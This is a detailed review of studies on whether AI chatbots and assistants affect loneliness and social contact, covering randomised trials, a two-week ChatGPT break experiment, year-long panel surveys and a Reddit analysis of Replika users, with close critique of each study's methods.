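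However, 31.6% of one group and 20.2% of the other already favoured AI at the start. With about 327 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only about one in a thousand trials. Perhaps people who disliked confiding in a machine were more likely to drop out when the prompts were personal. If so, those who stayed in the personal group were more open to AI from the start, and adjusting for their first answer would only partly correct for this.

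Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis, and found similar results. They asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred whether people had originally preferred the AI or a human.

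A greater willingness to confide in AI is not a loss of wellbeing. Conversation topic made no clear difference to loneliness or socialising in the 28-day trial, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom people actually turned to. But if social displacement does occur, meaning that people replace human contact with a technology, a shift in preferences like this would probably come first. The socialising scale could easily have missed the early stages of displacement because it is slow to register such changes.

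### Against word games, a journal and a fellow student

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots, which showed that both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week. 155 people finished, and the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

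The null result doesn't rule out an effect, since a trial of this size was likely to detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more. If starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.8, Guingrich and Graziano could have lowered that threshold to about 0.27 SD by adjusting for starting scores. Even 0.27 SD is far larger than any effect on loneliness in the ChatGPT trial.

They did find one difference on days 7 and 14, when the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 for the players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Using the chatbot may have made people want more human contact, or it may have left them feeling that something was missing. The questions didn't cover whose company people wanted, so either reading is possible.

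Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued with their assigned activity. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 40 had kept playing the word games and 14 had kept using Replika. This is decent evidence that Replika isn't especially habit-forming for people who were paid to try it, but much weaker evidence about people who download it because they want a companion.

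A comparison with word games can't show how a chatbot compares with a person. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) tested this with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, one group texted daily with a first-year student they did not know. Another chatted with "Sam", a chatbot that Li's team had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. A third wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

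Only the students who texted another person were less lonely on day 15, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot, Sam, did no better than the journal. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 99 people, enough to detect effects of roughly 0.4 SD without adjustment for starting scores. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit or harm from the chatbot.

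Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student might become a friend. The students who had texted a person were also the most likely to continue afterwards.

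### Relief after fifteen minutes

These results seem to conflict with those in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026). In one of its experiments, people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes chatting with a friendly chatbot, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person, about 7 points in each case. It fell 3 points with YouTube, which was not significant, and rose 5 points among people who did nothing.

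De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. But they had only 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human group, too few to tell whether the chatbot was as good as a person or somewhat worse. They excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension question, though the results held when they included these people. The group that did nothing is also an unrealistic comparison, because its members had to sit alone for 15 minutes without any device, which few lonely people would choose to do.

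The researchers then ran a week-long experiment in which one group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and another only answered a daily survey. Loneliness fell in both groups. According to UX Tigers, it fell by 10 points in the survey group, so about 7 points of the chatbot group's drop can be attributed to the chatbot. Answering questions every day may have made people feel that someone was interested in them. The chatbot group also spent about 20 minutes a day on the study, compared with less than two for the survey group, and 23% of its participants dropped out, compared with 14% of the survey group.

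De Freitas and colleagues, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, write that AI companions can reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness", at least over a day and a week. Their findings don't show that people become less lonely in general. They also found that people felt more heard by a chatbot instructed to be caring than by a general assistant, and that feeling heard helped explain the reduction in loneliness.

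### Against ordinary life

For a developer, the most useful comparison may be between people who use a chatbot and people who carry on as usual. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Flourish, an app built to improve wellbeing. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks it through with them and suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a mindful walk. The researchers assigned 486 students at three American institutions either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

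By week 6, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 SD. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, and slightly faster among those with the app. The app users also gained in belonging and resilience, and avoided small declines in mindfulness and in a broad measure of flourishing. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

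Flourish Science, which makes the app, had a large part in this trial. Two of the authors work for the company and sit on its board. Another author, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it. The remaining authors, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts of interest. There are reasons to take the results seriously, since the team registered its predictions in advance and published its data, and the two groups dropped out at similar rates. OpenAI had a similar interest in the ChatGPT trial, which it helped to run.

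The waiting list worries me less than it would in a drug trial, but it is a real weakness.

Students who had the app knew it was supposed to help, and that alone could make all their answers slightly more favourable. The evidence for each benefit is also weak, since the p-values for the changes over time lie between 0.02 and 0.05 and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes. Improvement in several outcomes is more persuasive than improvement in one, but people who feel more cheerful tend to answer all such questions more favourably.

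A much larger trial had the opposite result. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers asked half of 12,365 people to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the other half went about their normal lives. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they reported more loneliness, more depressive feelings and lower life satisfaction than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

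Unlike the study by Fang and colleagues, this trial included a group with no assigned conversations. With about 6,200 people in each group, it could detect effects of around 0.05 SD, so the differences may be real but very small for any one person. As in the Flourish trial, participants knew which group they were in, but here the expectation that talking helps would have pushed the result in the opposite direction from the one found. The fall in time spent with friends and family is the most direct sign of social displacement in any of these trials.

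A smaller trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025), described by Guingrich and Graziano, had more mixed results. The researchers encouraged 89 people to use chatbots in a social and emotional way for ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as normal. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more.

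### How far the results fit together

| Trial | People | Length | Chatbot | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 1 week | Caring companion | Daily survey only | Fell more with the chatbot |
| Li | 296 | 2 weeks | Supportive "friend" | Fellow student, or journal | Worse than the student, no better than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 3 weeks | Replika | Word games | No significant difference |
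| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | ChatGPT | Other modes and topics | No clear difference |
| Fortune | 12,365 | 4 weeks | AI chatbots | Ordinary life | Higher with the chatbot |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Flourish | Waiting list | Fell slightly faster with the app |

The studies disagree partly because they compared chatbots with different things. Using a chatbot was better than sitting alone with nothing to do, about as good as keeping a journal, and worse than talking with a fellow student.

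The timing of the questions matters too. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt within minutes of a conversation, whereas most of the longer trials used questionnaires about how people feel in general. In Li's experiment, students were in a better mood after talking to Sam, but their loneliness had not changed two weeks later. Someone could easily feel better for an hour each evening and still give the same answer when asked how often they feel left out.

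Trial length explains less. The favourable results came after one week and six weeks, and the least favourable after four weeks. All of these trials are short compared with the months or years it can take to make friends or lose touch with them.

The Flourish trial and the trial of 12,365 people both lasted for weeks and compared a chatbot with ordinary life, so neither timing nor the comparison can explain why their results disagree. The difference may come from the products. Flourish users spent roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week on an app that encouraged them to do things with other people, while participants in the larger trial had personal conversations with a chatbot for their own sake. The chatbots' warmth is less likely to be the reason, because Kirk and colleagues found that inviting a bond made no measurable difference to users' emotional health over a month. Students' expectations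 could also explain much of the Flourish result. The larger trial deserves more weight on whether personal conversations with an ordinary chatbot make people less lonely, but it didn't test an app designed to get people to do things with others.

The participants also differ. First-year students are surrounded by potential friends, so they have good alternatives to a chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the study with Sam, told UBC News that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. None of these trials tested that. Most of the people in the ChatGPT trial had never used a companion chatbot, and 56% were married or in a relationship.

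Nearly all participants used a chatbot because a researcher had asked them to. In the short experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated the AI above a human stranger only if they had wanted the AI, even though an automated check found its replies equally empathetic whether or not they had. Trials that assign chatbots to everyone may therefore understate how much willing users enjoy them. It is unknown whether they also understate the benefit or the harm. To learn how an assistant affects people who already choose to talk to it for half an hour every night, researchers would have to ask some of them to stop.

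## What happens when regular users stop using AI assistants?

Some researchers now take AI assistants away from people instead of introducing them, partly because a trial that introduces people to ChatGPT works best with volunteers who don't already use it, and there are fewer of them each year. People who have avoided AI are probably unusual in other ways too. New users may also differ from established ones. Someone who has used an assistant for three years may have stopped asking colleagues how to word a difficult email, and a four-week trial is too short for such habits to form. Dora Zhao led the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks. She told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many experiments had already covered what happens when people start using AI. Her team wanted to know about sustained use.

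A deactivation experiment measures how a break affects people who have adapted to AI, so it can't show how their lives would have gone if they had never started using it. People who give up an assistant have to manage without a tool they have organised their work around, and they may have lost skills or contacts they once relied on.

### The precedent from social media

Economists developed this design to study social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run before the 2020 US presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week only.

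Having the comparison group quit for a week reduced the contrast between the two groups, but it also meant that everyone saw themselves as taking part in a study about quitting. As a result, people in the six-week group had less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and the two groups were more likely to finish at similar rates.

People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations (SD) better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram the difference was 0.041 SD, which was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes. Averaged across the two platforms and three questions, the change was equivalent to about 4 in 100 people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

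Seven earlier, smaller trials found that giving up social media had an average benefit of 0.11 SD, about two to three times the benefit found in these experiments.

Quitting also did little to reduce people's overall phone use. Allcott and colleagues tracked app use for some participants and found that those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it but only 9 minutes less on apps overall. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so any benefit of leaving it came from switching apps rather than spending more time offline.

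### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues adapted this design for AI assistants between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 ChatGPT users in the United States and enrolled 625. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day.

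Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. It also checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, including phones. The researchers relied on participants to report any use of other assistants on a phone. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules. The main results include people who broke the rules, so the effect of full abstinence could be somewhat larger.

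Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84.4% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. The trial therefore mainly tests what happens when people lose a practical tool.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed from its starting point than the one-day group did, averaged over the break.

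| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of social interactions, reported daily | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, reported daily | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, reported daily | −0.05 | 0.576 |

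The increases in social support and in-person contact remained significant after correction for multiple outcomes. The groups did not differ significantly in average time spent socialising, but the difference grew by about 0.024 SD a day. At that rate, they would have started about level and ended roughly 0.3 SD apart.

The result for social support is slightly odd because Zhao and colleagues measured it with the Lubben scale, which is slow to register changes. Participants may have renewed some contacts, or they may have had the same friends as before and felt surer of them after a few more conversations.

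The researchers had considered whether AI helps people's social lives by saving them time at work. If so, people who gave it up should have worked longer and seen less of others, but working hours hardly changed and social contact rose. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out that the trial did not establish whether people got as much done in those hours, or did it as well.

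Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or the broad measure of psychological wellbeing. The findings offer little reason to take a break if wellbeing is only a matter of feeling good, but more reason if friendship is good in itself.

### After the break

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered a follow-up survey. Those who had gone without AI for two weeks were 0.16 SD less lonely than the comparison group (p = 0.016). This doesn't show that the effect grew from its average of 0.10 SD during the break, because the later estimate comes from a single survey of fewer people and its 95% confidence interval, about −0.30 to −0.03, includes a reduction of 0.10 SD.

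The difference may have lasted because people kept using AI less. The two-week group reported spending less time on it than the comparison group, by 0.43 SD. However, 326 participants shared their ChatGPT usage records, which showed no significant difference between the groups in messages or time spent. The records are noisy and cover only ChatGPT, so the participants' reports may still be accurate. But the mismatch is a reason for caution about the other results, which are also self-reported.

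At the follow-up, the two-week group also felt more competent and more autonomous than the comparison group, both by 0.18 SD. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that effects on psychological needs take longer to develop.

A small diary study points to another explanation. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. The participants found this frustrating, put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long their work would take. But they also felt that the work was more their own. Someone in this position might feel slow and clumsy during the break, then proud of having coped once the assistant is back. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that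 this happened in the larger trial. The result for autonomy is also borderline, with a corrected p-value of 0.050.

The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more. This fits the case for studying established users, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign when people joined ChatGPT. Early adopters may have had different jobs or social lives, which could explain why they gained more from a break.

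The effect of stopping did not depend on how much time people spent on AI each day. This counts against the idea that AI crowds out human contact, because the heaviest users should then have gained most from stopping. However, people may have estimated their daily use badly, which would hide such a pattern. The kind of question people take to an assistant may also matter more than the time they spend with it.

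### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues propose that AI can cause social displacement even when people don't use it for company. This concern is separate from the displacement that researchers look for among users of companion chatbots. Someone who calls a relative for a recipe may end up talking about other things, and someone who asks an assistant instead misses that conversation. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes, and others brainstormed with colleagues.

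Other researchers have found signs of the same thing at work and at university. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Claude had become the first place they went with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one employee said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports interviews with 17 computing students in North America, some of whom felt isolated and missed solving problems with friends. When students asked classmates for help, the classmates often passed on an AI's answer or told them to ask the AI.

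These descriptions come from people who already use AI, and they can't show how much contact it has replaced. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by giving 248 knowledge workers a series of imagined work situations. Participants were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when the situation involved working with AI, especially if the task was brainstorming. The reduction was smaller when colleagues could see the AI being used in a shared workspace. But people may not act as they say they would. Chow and colleagues also describe earlier research in which frequent AI use at work was associated with more loneliness but also made employees want company, which led them to help colleagues more. If so, people may make up for some of the contact they lose.

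Asking a person for help has social drawbacks that asking an assistant doesn't. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues worried about being a burden, and one mentioned a Korean expression, "finger prince" or "finger princess", for people who ask others things they could easily look up. When participants had to ask people anyway during the break from AI, two found them more helpful than the AI had been.

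In the larger trial, Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group to describe how their social interactions had changed, and used a language model to sort the answers. About 42% described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience. Only 7.7% said they had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Slightly more, 9.2%, mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on a device. The 7.7% figure may be too low, because the question was open-ended and people don't always notice why their habits change, but it is still thin support for the proposed mechanism.

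### Why the mediation analysis is only suggestive

The researchers also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the break's effect on loneliness may have come through time spent socialising. They estimated how much the break changed that time after one week, then how strongly that time predicted loneliness at the end of the break, allowing for people's starting scores. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, which was −0.025 SD (95% confidence interval −0.057 to −0.001). In a separate analysis, the indirect effect through satisfaction with social contact was −0.054 SD (−0.104 to −0.010).

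Random assignment determined who gave up AI but not who then went out more, so it protects only the first of these steps from confounding. Suppose a participant's old friend came to stay in the first week. The participant would socialise more that week and might feel less lonely the next, and the analysis would count this as evidence that socialising accounted for the effect. Feeling less lonely can also make people more willing to go out, so some of the influence may run the other way.

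Satisfaction with one's social life is also very similar to loneliness. Someone who feels better connected will probably report both more satisfaction and less loneliness, so saying that one led to the other explains little. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say only that changes in social contact "may have contributed" to the result. To test the mechanism directly, researchers could have some people give up AI only for questions they could ask someone they know. If loneliness fell as much in that group as among people who gave up AI completely, the explanation would be much more convincing.

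### How well the result holds up

The most serious weakness is uneven dropout. The two-week group's completion rate was about 12 percentage points higher than the one-day group's, perhaps because its members could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The gap was about two points in the Facebook and Instagram experiments.

The researchers' reweighting for dropout only partly answers this objection. Allcott and colleagues also used a stricter check, based on worst-case assumptions about who left. It removes enough people from the group with more finishers to equalize the completion rates, once from the top of the scale and once from the bottom. In the AI trial, this would mean removing about 14% of the two-week group's finishers. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the effect could lie anywhere between a reduction of about 0.35 SD and an increase of about 0.15 SD. Adjusting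 for starting scores would narrow the range, but probably not enough to rule out zero. Dropout was probably not that lopsided, but the result still depends on assumptions about the people who left.

Participants also knew how long their break was, and the researchers paid them to take it, both of which could have influenced their answers. Giving the comparison group a one-day break reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone who has just spent two weeks without AI has more reason to look for changes than someone who missed a day. The lack of any effect on mood is some reassurance, since people who were simply giving favourable answers, or were pleased about the $80, would probably have reported feeling happier too. This doesn't rule out bias among people who expected a break from AI to improve their social lives in particular.

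The sample was small for the effect it found, only a third of the size the researchers had planned. They had also registered a plan to compare the groups at the final survey, but used all the surveys instead. They report that the planned type of analysis, reweighted for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction. Early social media trials were about as small as this one, and the much larger experiments that followed found smaller effects. If research on AI follows the same pattern, the true effect on loneliness may be nearer 0.05 SD.

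The design can't separate the effects of giving up AI from those of spending less time at a screen. Participants may have cut their screen time, as some said they did, and any break from a screen might have helped their social lives as much. The researchers checked for AI use but, unlike Allcott and colleagues, did not report what people did on other apps. A third group that gave up something else for two weeks, such as online video, would help separate these effects.

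The other possible explanation is novelty. Two weeks without AI is unusual and gives people something to talk about. The evidence counts somewhat against this. The effects of novelty should fade, but the difference in social contact widened during the break, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks later.

OpenAI paid for participants' compensation through a research grant, but the researchers say it had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. The finding that people were less lonely without ChatGPT is also unfavorable to OpenAI.

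The result is reasonable evidence that practical use of AI can replace some human contact, and weaker evidence that this makes people lonelier. It applies only to users who would give up AI for $40 a week, and those who would need more may include the most dependent.

When a trial assigns individuals one at a time to stop using AI, the people around them keep using it. A student who gives up AI and asks a classmate for help may still get an answer from ChatGPT. If a whole class or office stopped together, people might turn to each other far more, but this kind of trial can't measure that.

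## What do studies that follow users for a year show?

Most randomised trials of chatbots end within six weeks, and Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial lasted three weeks. Evidence about longer periods comes mostly from surveys of people who chose whether to use a chatbot. If the heaviest users are also the loneliest, chatbots may have made them lonelier, loneliness may have led them to chatbots, or something else, such as an illness that keeps people at home, may have led to both.

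Surveys that question people only once can't distinguish between these, and their results conflict. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. The 11.8% who gave companionship as their main reason scored about half a point (somewhat more than a third of a standard deviation) lower on a seven-point wellbeing scale than otherwise similar users. But in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, older people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't.

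Among the Character.AI users, the gap in wellbeing was wider for people who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more. Zhang and colleagues found these patterns only when they grouped people by their stated main reason for using chatbots. About half of the participants described their chatbot as a friend, partner or something similar, whatever their main reason. When the researchers grouped people by these descriptions instead, neither pattern was significant.

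People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for company, which suggests that some of the unhappiness came first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether unhappiness leads to this kind of use or results from it. Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, went further in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a single survey can't show that.

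### Comparing people with themselves

Panel studies are better because researchers can compare each person's answers with that person's own average. The table shows the weekly hours of social chatbot use and the loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 100, that three invented people reported in three surveys.

| Person | Measure | January | May | September | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
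| | Loneliness | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | Hours | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| | Loneliness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Carla | Hours | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| | Loneliness | 65 | 65 | 80 | 70 |

Ana's chatbot use rose steadily and Ben's went up and down, but neither of them felt more or less lonely as their use changed. Chatbots look harmful when we compare people's averages, because each extra hour of use goes with four or five more points of loneliness. Subtracting each person's average from their own measurements removes the effect of whatever makes Ben lonelier than Ana, perhaps shyness or living in a remote village.

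Carla's chatbot use and loneliness do rise and fall together. In September, she spent four hours more than usual with the chatbot, and her loneliness score was 10 points higher than usual. But if her closest friend moved abroad in August, that alone could have raised both numbers, and subtracting her averages wouldn't remove that effect.

The order of events can help. Researchers can check whether unusually heavy use in one survey predicts unusual loneliness in the next:

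loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × use last time + noise

Each quantity here is the difference from the person's own average. If b is above zero, increases in use tend to come before increases in loneliness. A second equation, with use on the left, tests the opposite direction. The move by Carla's friend could still make the results misleading, for instance if Carla started using the chatbot more as soon as the friend announced the move but felt the loss only later.

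Separating stable differences from changes in this way takes at least three surveys, and it can fail even then. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used three surveys, but its within-person model did not produce a stable solution. The researchers instead used a model that mixes changes within people with differences between them. In that model, support from chatbots was linked to less loneliness later on, but also to more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

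### Four surveys of the general public

The best evidence on whether social chatbot use predicts loneliness, or loneliness predicts use, comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026). Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in four countries every four months for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, and that 979 took all four surveys. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

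People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. Increases in use also predicted further increases in isolation four months later. When Folk and Dunn repeated the analysis with a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected again predicted more chatbot use later, but more use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Both measures provide evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, but only the single question about isolation provides evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier. If loneliness does lead people to chatbots, surveys like the one of Character.AI users exaggerate any harm, because some of the gap in wellbeing existed before people started using the app.

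Elizabeth Dunn attributes the disagreement to a difference in how easily the two measures change. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use is unlikely to change, while feelings of isolation come and go. This explanation is plausible, and it would also mean that the harm, if real, is fairly shallow, at least within a year.

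A more mundane explanation is that single questions produce noisy answers. Someone who feels very isolated in spring might choose a middle option on the survey while already turning to a chatbot for company. If they report their isolation more accurately in the next survey, the increase will look like an effect of the chatbot.

This error can be large enough to matter. Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and people's true loneliness has a correlation of 0.5 with their true loneliness at the next survey and 0.3 with their current chatbot use. If half of the variation in answers is noise, the analysis will still suggest that each extra SD of use leads to 0.06 SD more loneliness at the next survey. With a better scale, where only a tenth of the variation is noise, the false effect shrinks to 0.02 SD. So a study could find a link on a single question and no significant link on a broader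 scale even if chatbots had no effect. The non-significant result also doesn't show that chatbots leave social connection unharmed, since the study may have missed a small effect.

Folk and Dunn checked one rival explanation by asking about major events, including moving house, a break-up and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people felt less connected after a break-up but did not use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't explain the pattern. But asking about major events can't rule out other causes, such as a quarrel with a sister or depression that develops gradually.

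In each survey, only 26 to 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially. If that share also holds for the people who answered every survey, the results depend mostly on fewer than 300 users. The question about social use also combined seeking companionship with asking for advice on life decisions, and these could have opposite effects. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. The man in the new city, who rehearses talks with his manager and chats about his evening, would have to report both uses in one answer.

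Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The study is good evidence that loneliness comes before social chatbot use for many people, and weaker evidence that using the chatbots makes loneliness worse.

### Character.AI users a year later

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Zhang and several of the same researchers have since followed Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions*, surveying 1,182 people and questioning 439 of them again about a year later. Both studies recruited people in the same way from the same website, and their samples are almost identical in gender, relationship status and experience with the app. The studies probably share many participants, so they shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

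The researchers looked at how intensively people used chatbots at the start of the study, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. None of these had a significant direct link to wellbeing a year later, once the researchers adjusted for initial wellbeing and later use. The estimates were −0.03 or −0.04 SD.

They did find indirect links through continued use. People whose intensity of use was one SD above average at the start were still 0.42 SD above average a year later, and each additional SD of intensity at that point was associated with 0.08 SD lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of −0.03 SD, or about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. The indirect links for confiding and for companionship were each −0.02 SD, although a second measure of companionship gave −0.01 SD, which was not significant.

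These numbers are tiny, and the direction of causation is uncertain because the second half of the calculation compares use and wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month and turned to Character.AI in the eleventh would fit the pattern.

To test how much timing mattered, the researchers simulated use at points between the two surveys by blending the starting and final measurements. The link between use and wellbeing stayed negative throughout, which they take as a sign that the finding is robust. But the link weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. We would expect this if unhappiness leads people to use chatbots, though it would also happen if only recent use did harm.

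The study also can't show whether chatbot use reduced people's contact with others, although its title refers to "lower human interaction". People who used chatbots more intensively at the end of the year spent less time with others in person. They had also reported lower wellbeing, and time with others accounted for about −0.02 SD of that link. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, with one question about the past week, so some heavy users may have seen few people all along. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks is better evidence of displacement, because its researchers chose at random who stopped.

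The two Character.AI studies also found opposite relationships between intensity of use and wellbeing. In the first, wellbeing was 0.27 points higher for each SD of intensity, after adjustment for companionship use. The intensity scale may be partly responsible, since it mixes hours of use with attitudes. One of its seven items is about being proud to tell people about using chatbots, and happier people may find that easier to agree with.

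The year-long study is more informative about how use develops. About a quarter of the participants who returned, 108 people, had stopped using chatbots. Among the rest, one kind of use tended to be followed by another. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them a year later, even after the researchers allowed for how much they had done so at first. Someone who starts talking to a fictional detective for fun every evening may end up doing it for company. A developer who only asks new users why they came would miss such changes.

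Dropout makes changes in the averages hard to interpret. Mean life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but at least part of the difference comes from who answered. The people who returned had been less happy and less intensive users at the start than those who did not. About 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment website by the time of the second survey, so the researchers could not reach them.

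### What Replika users wrote

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of surveys by studying what people write without being asked. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts by people who had written phrases such as "my Replika". It compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community.

This study was a quasi-experiment because the researchers could not assign anyone to use Replika and instead compared its users with three existing groups. One discussed ChatGPT and similar assistants, another discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third posted about films or cute animals and not about AI. The researchers used each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, then compared people with similar estimates.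 This matching left 1,984 Replika users.

To estimate the effect, they subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among film fans, the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points. Like the within-person comparison, this removes stable differences between people. It also removes the effects of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a pandemic.

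Yuan and colleagues found that the share of Replika users' posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the three matched groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. They also report a relative difference that sounds far more alarming, with lonely language 63 to 106% more common among Replika users than in the matched groups.

Much of that gap seems to come from the comparison groups. Lonely posts apparently rose by only about 3% among Replika users but fell by 30 to 47% among the others. The matching may have caused part of that fall. To find film fans who resembled Replika users, the researchers had to favour those who had written unusually many lonely posts that year, and people selected in a bad year tend to look better the next year whatever they do. This objection is weaker for suicidal language, which rose by about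 12% among Replika users themselves.

The measurements are also crude. Software judged whether each post sounded lonely, and it was right about 90% of the time in tests. If 10 posts in 1,000 express loneliness and the software is equally accurate on lonely and other posts, it will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99. A change of half a percentage point could then just as easily come from users writing about different subjects as from a change in how lonely they feel.

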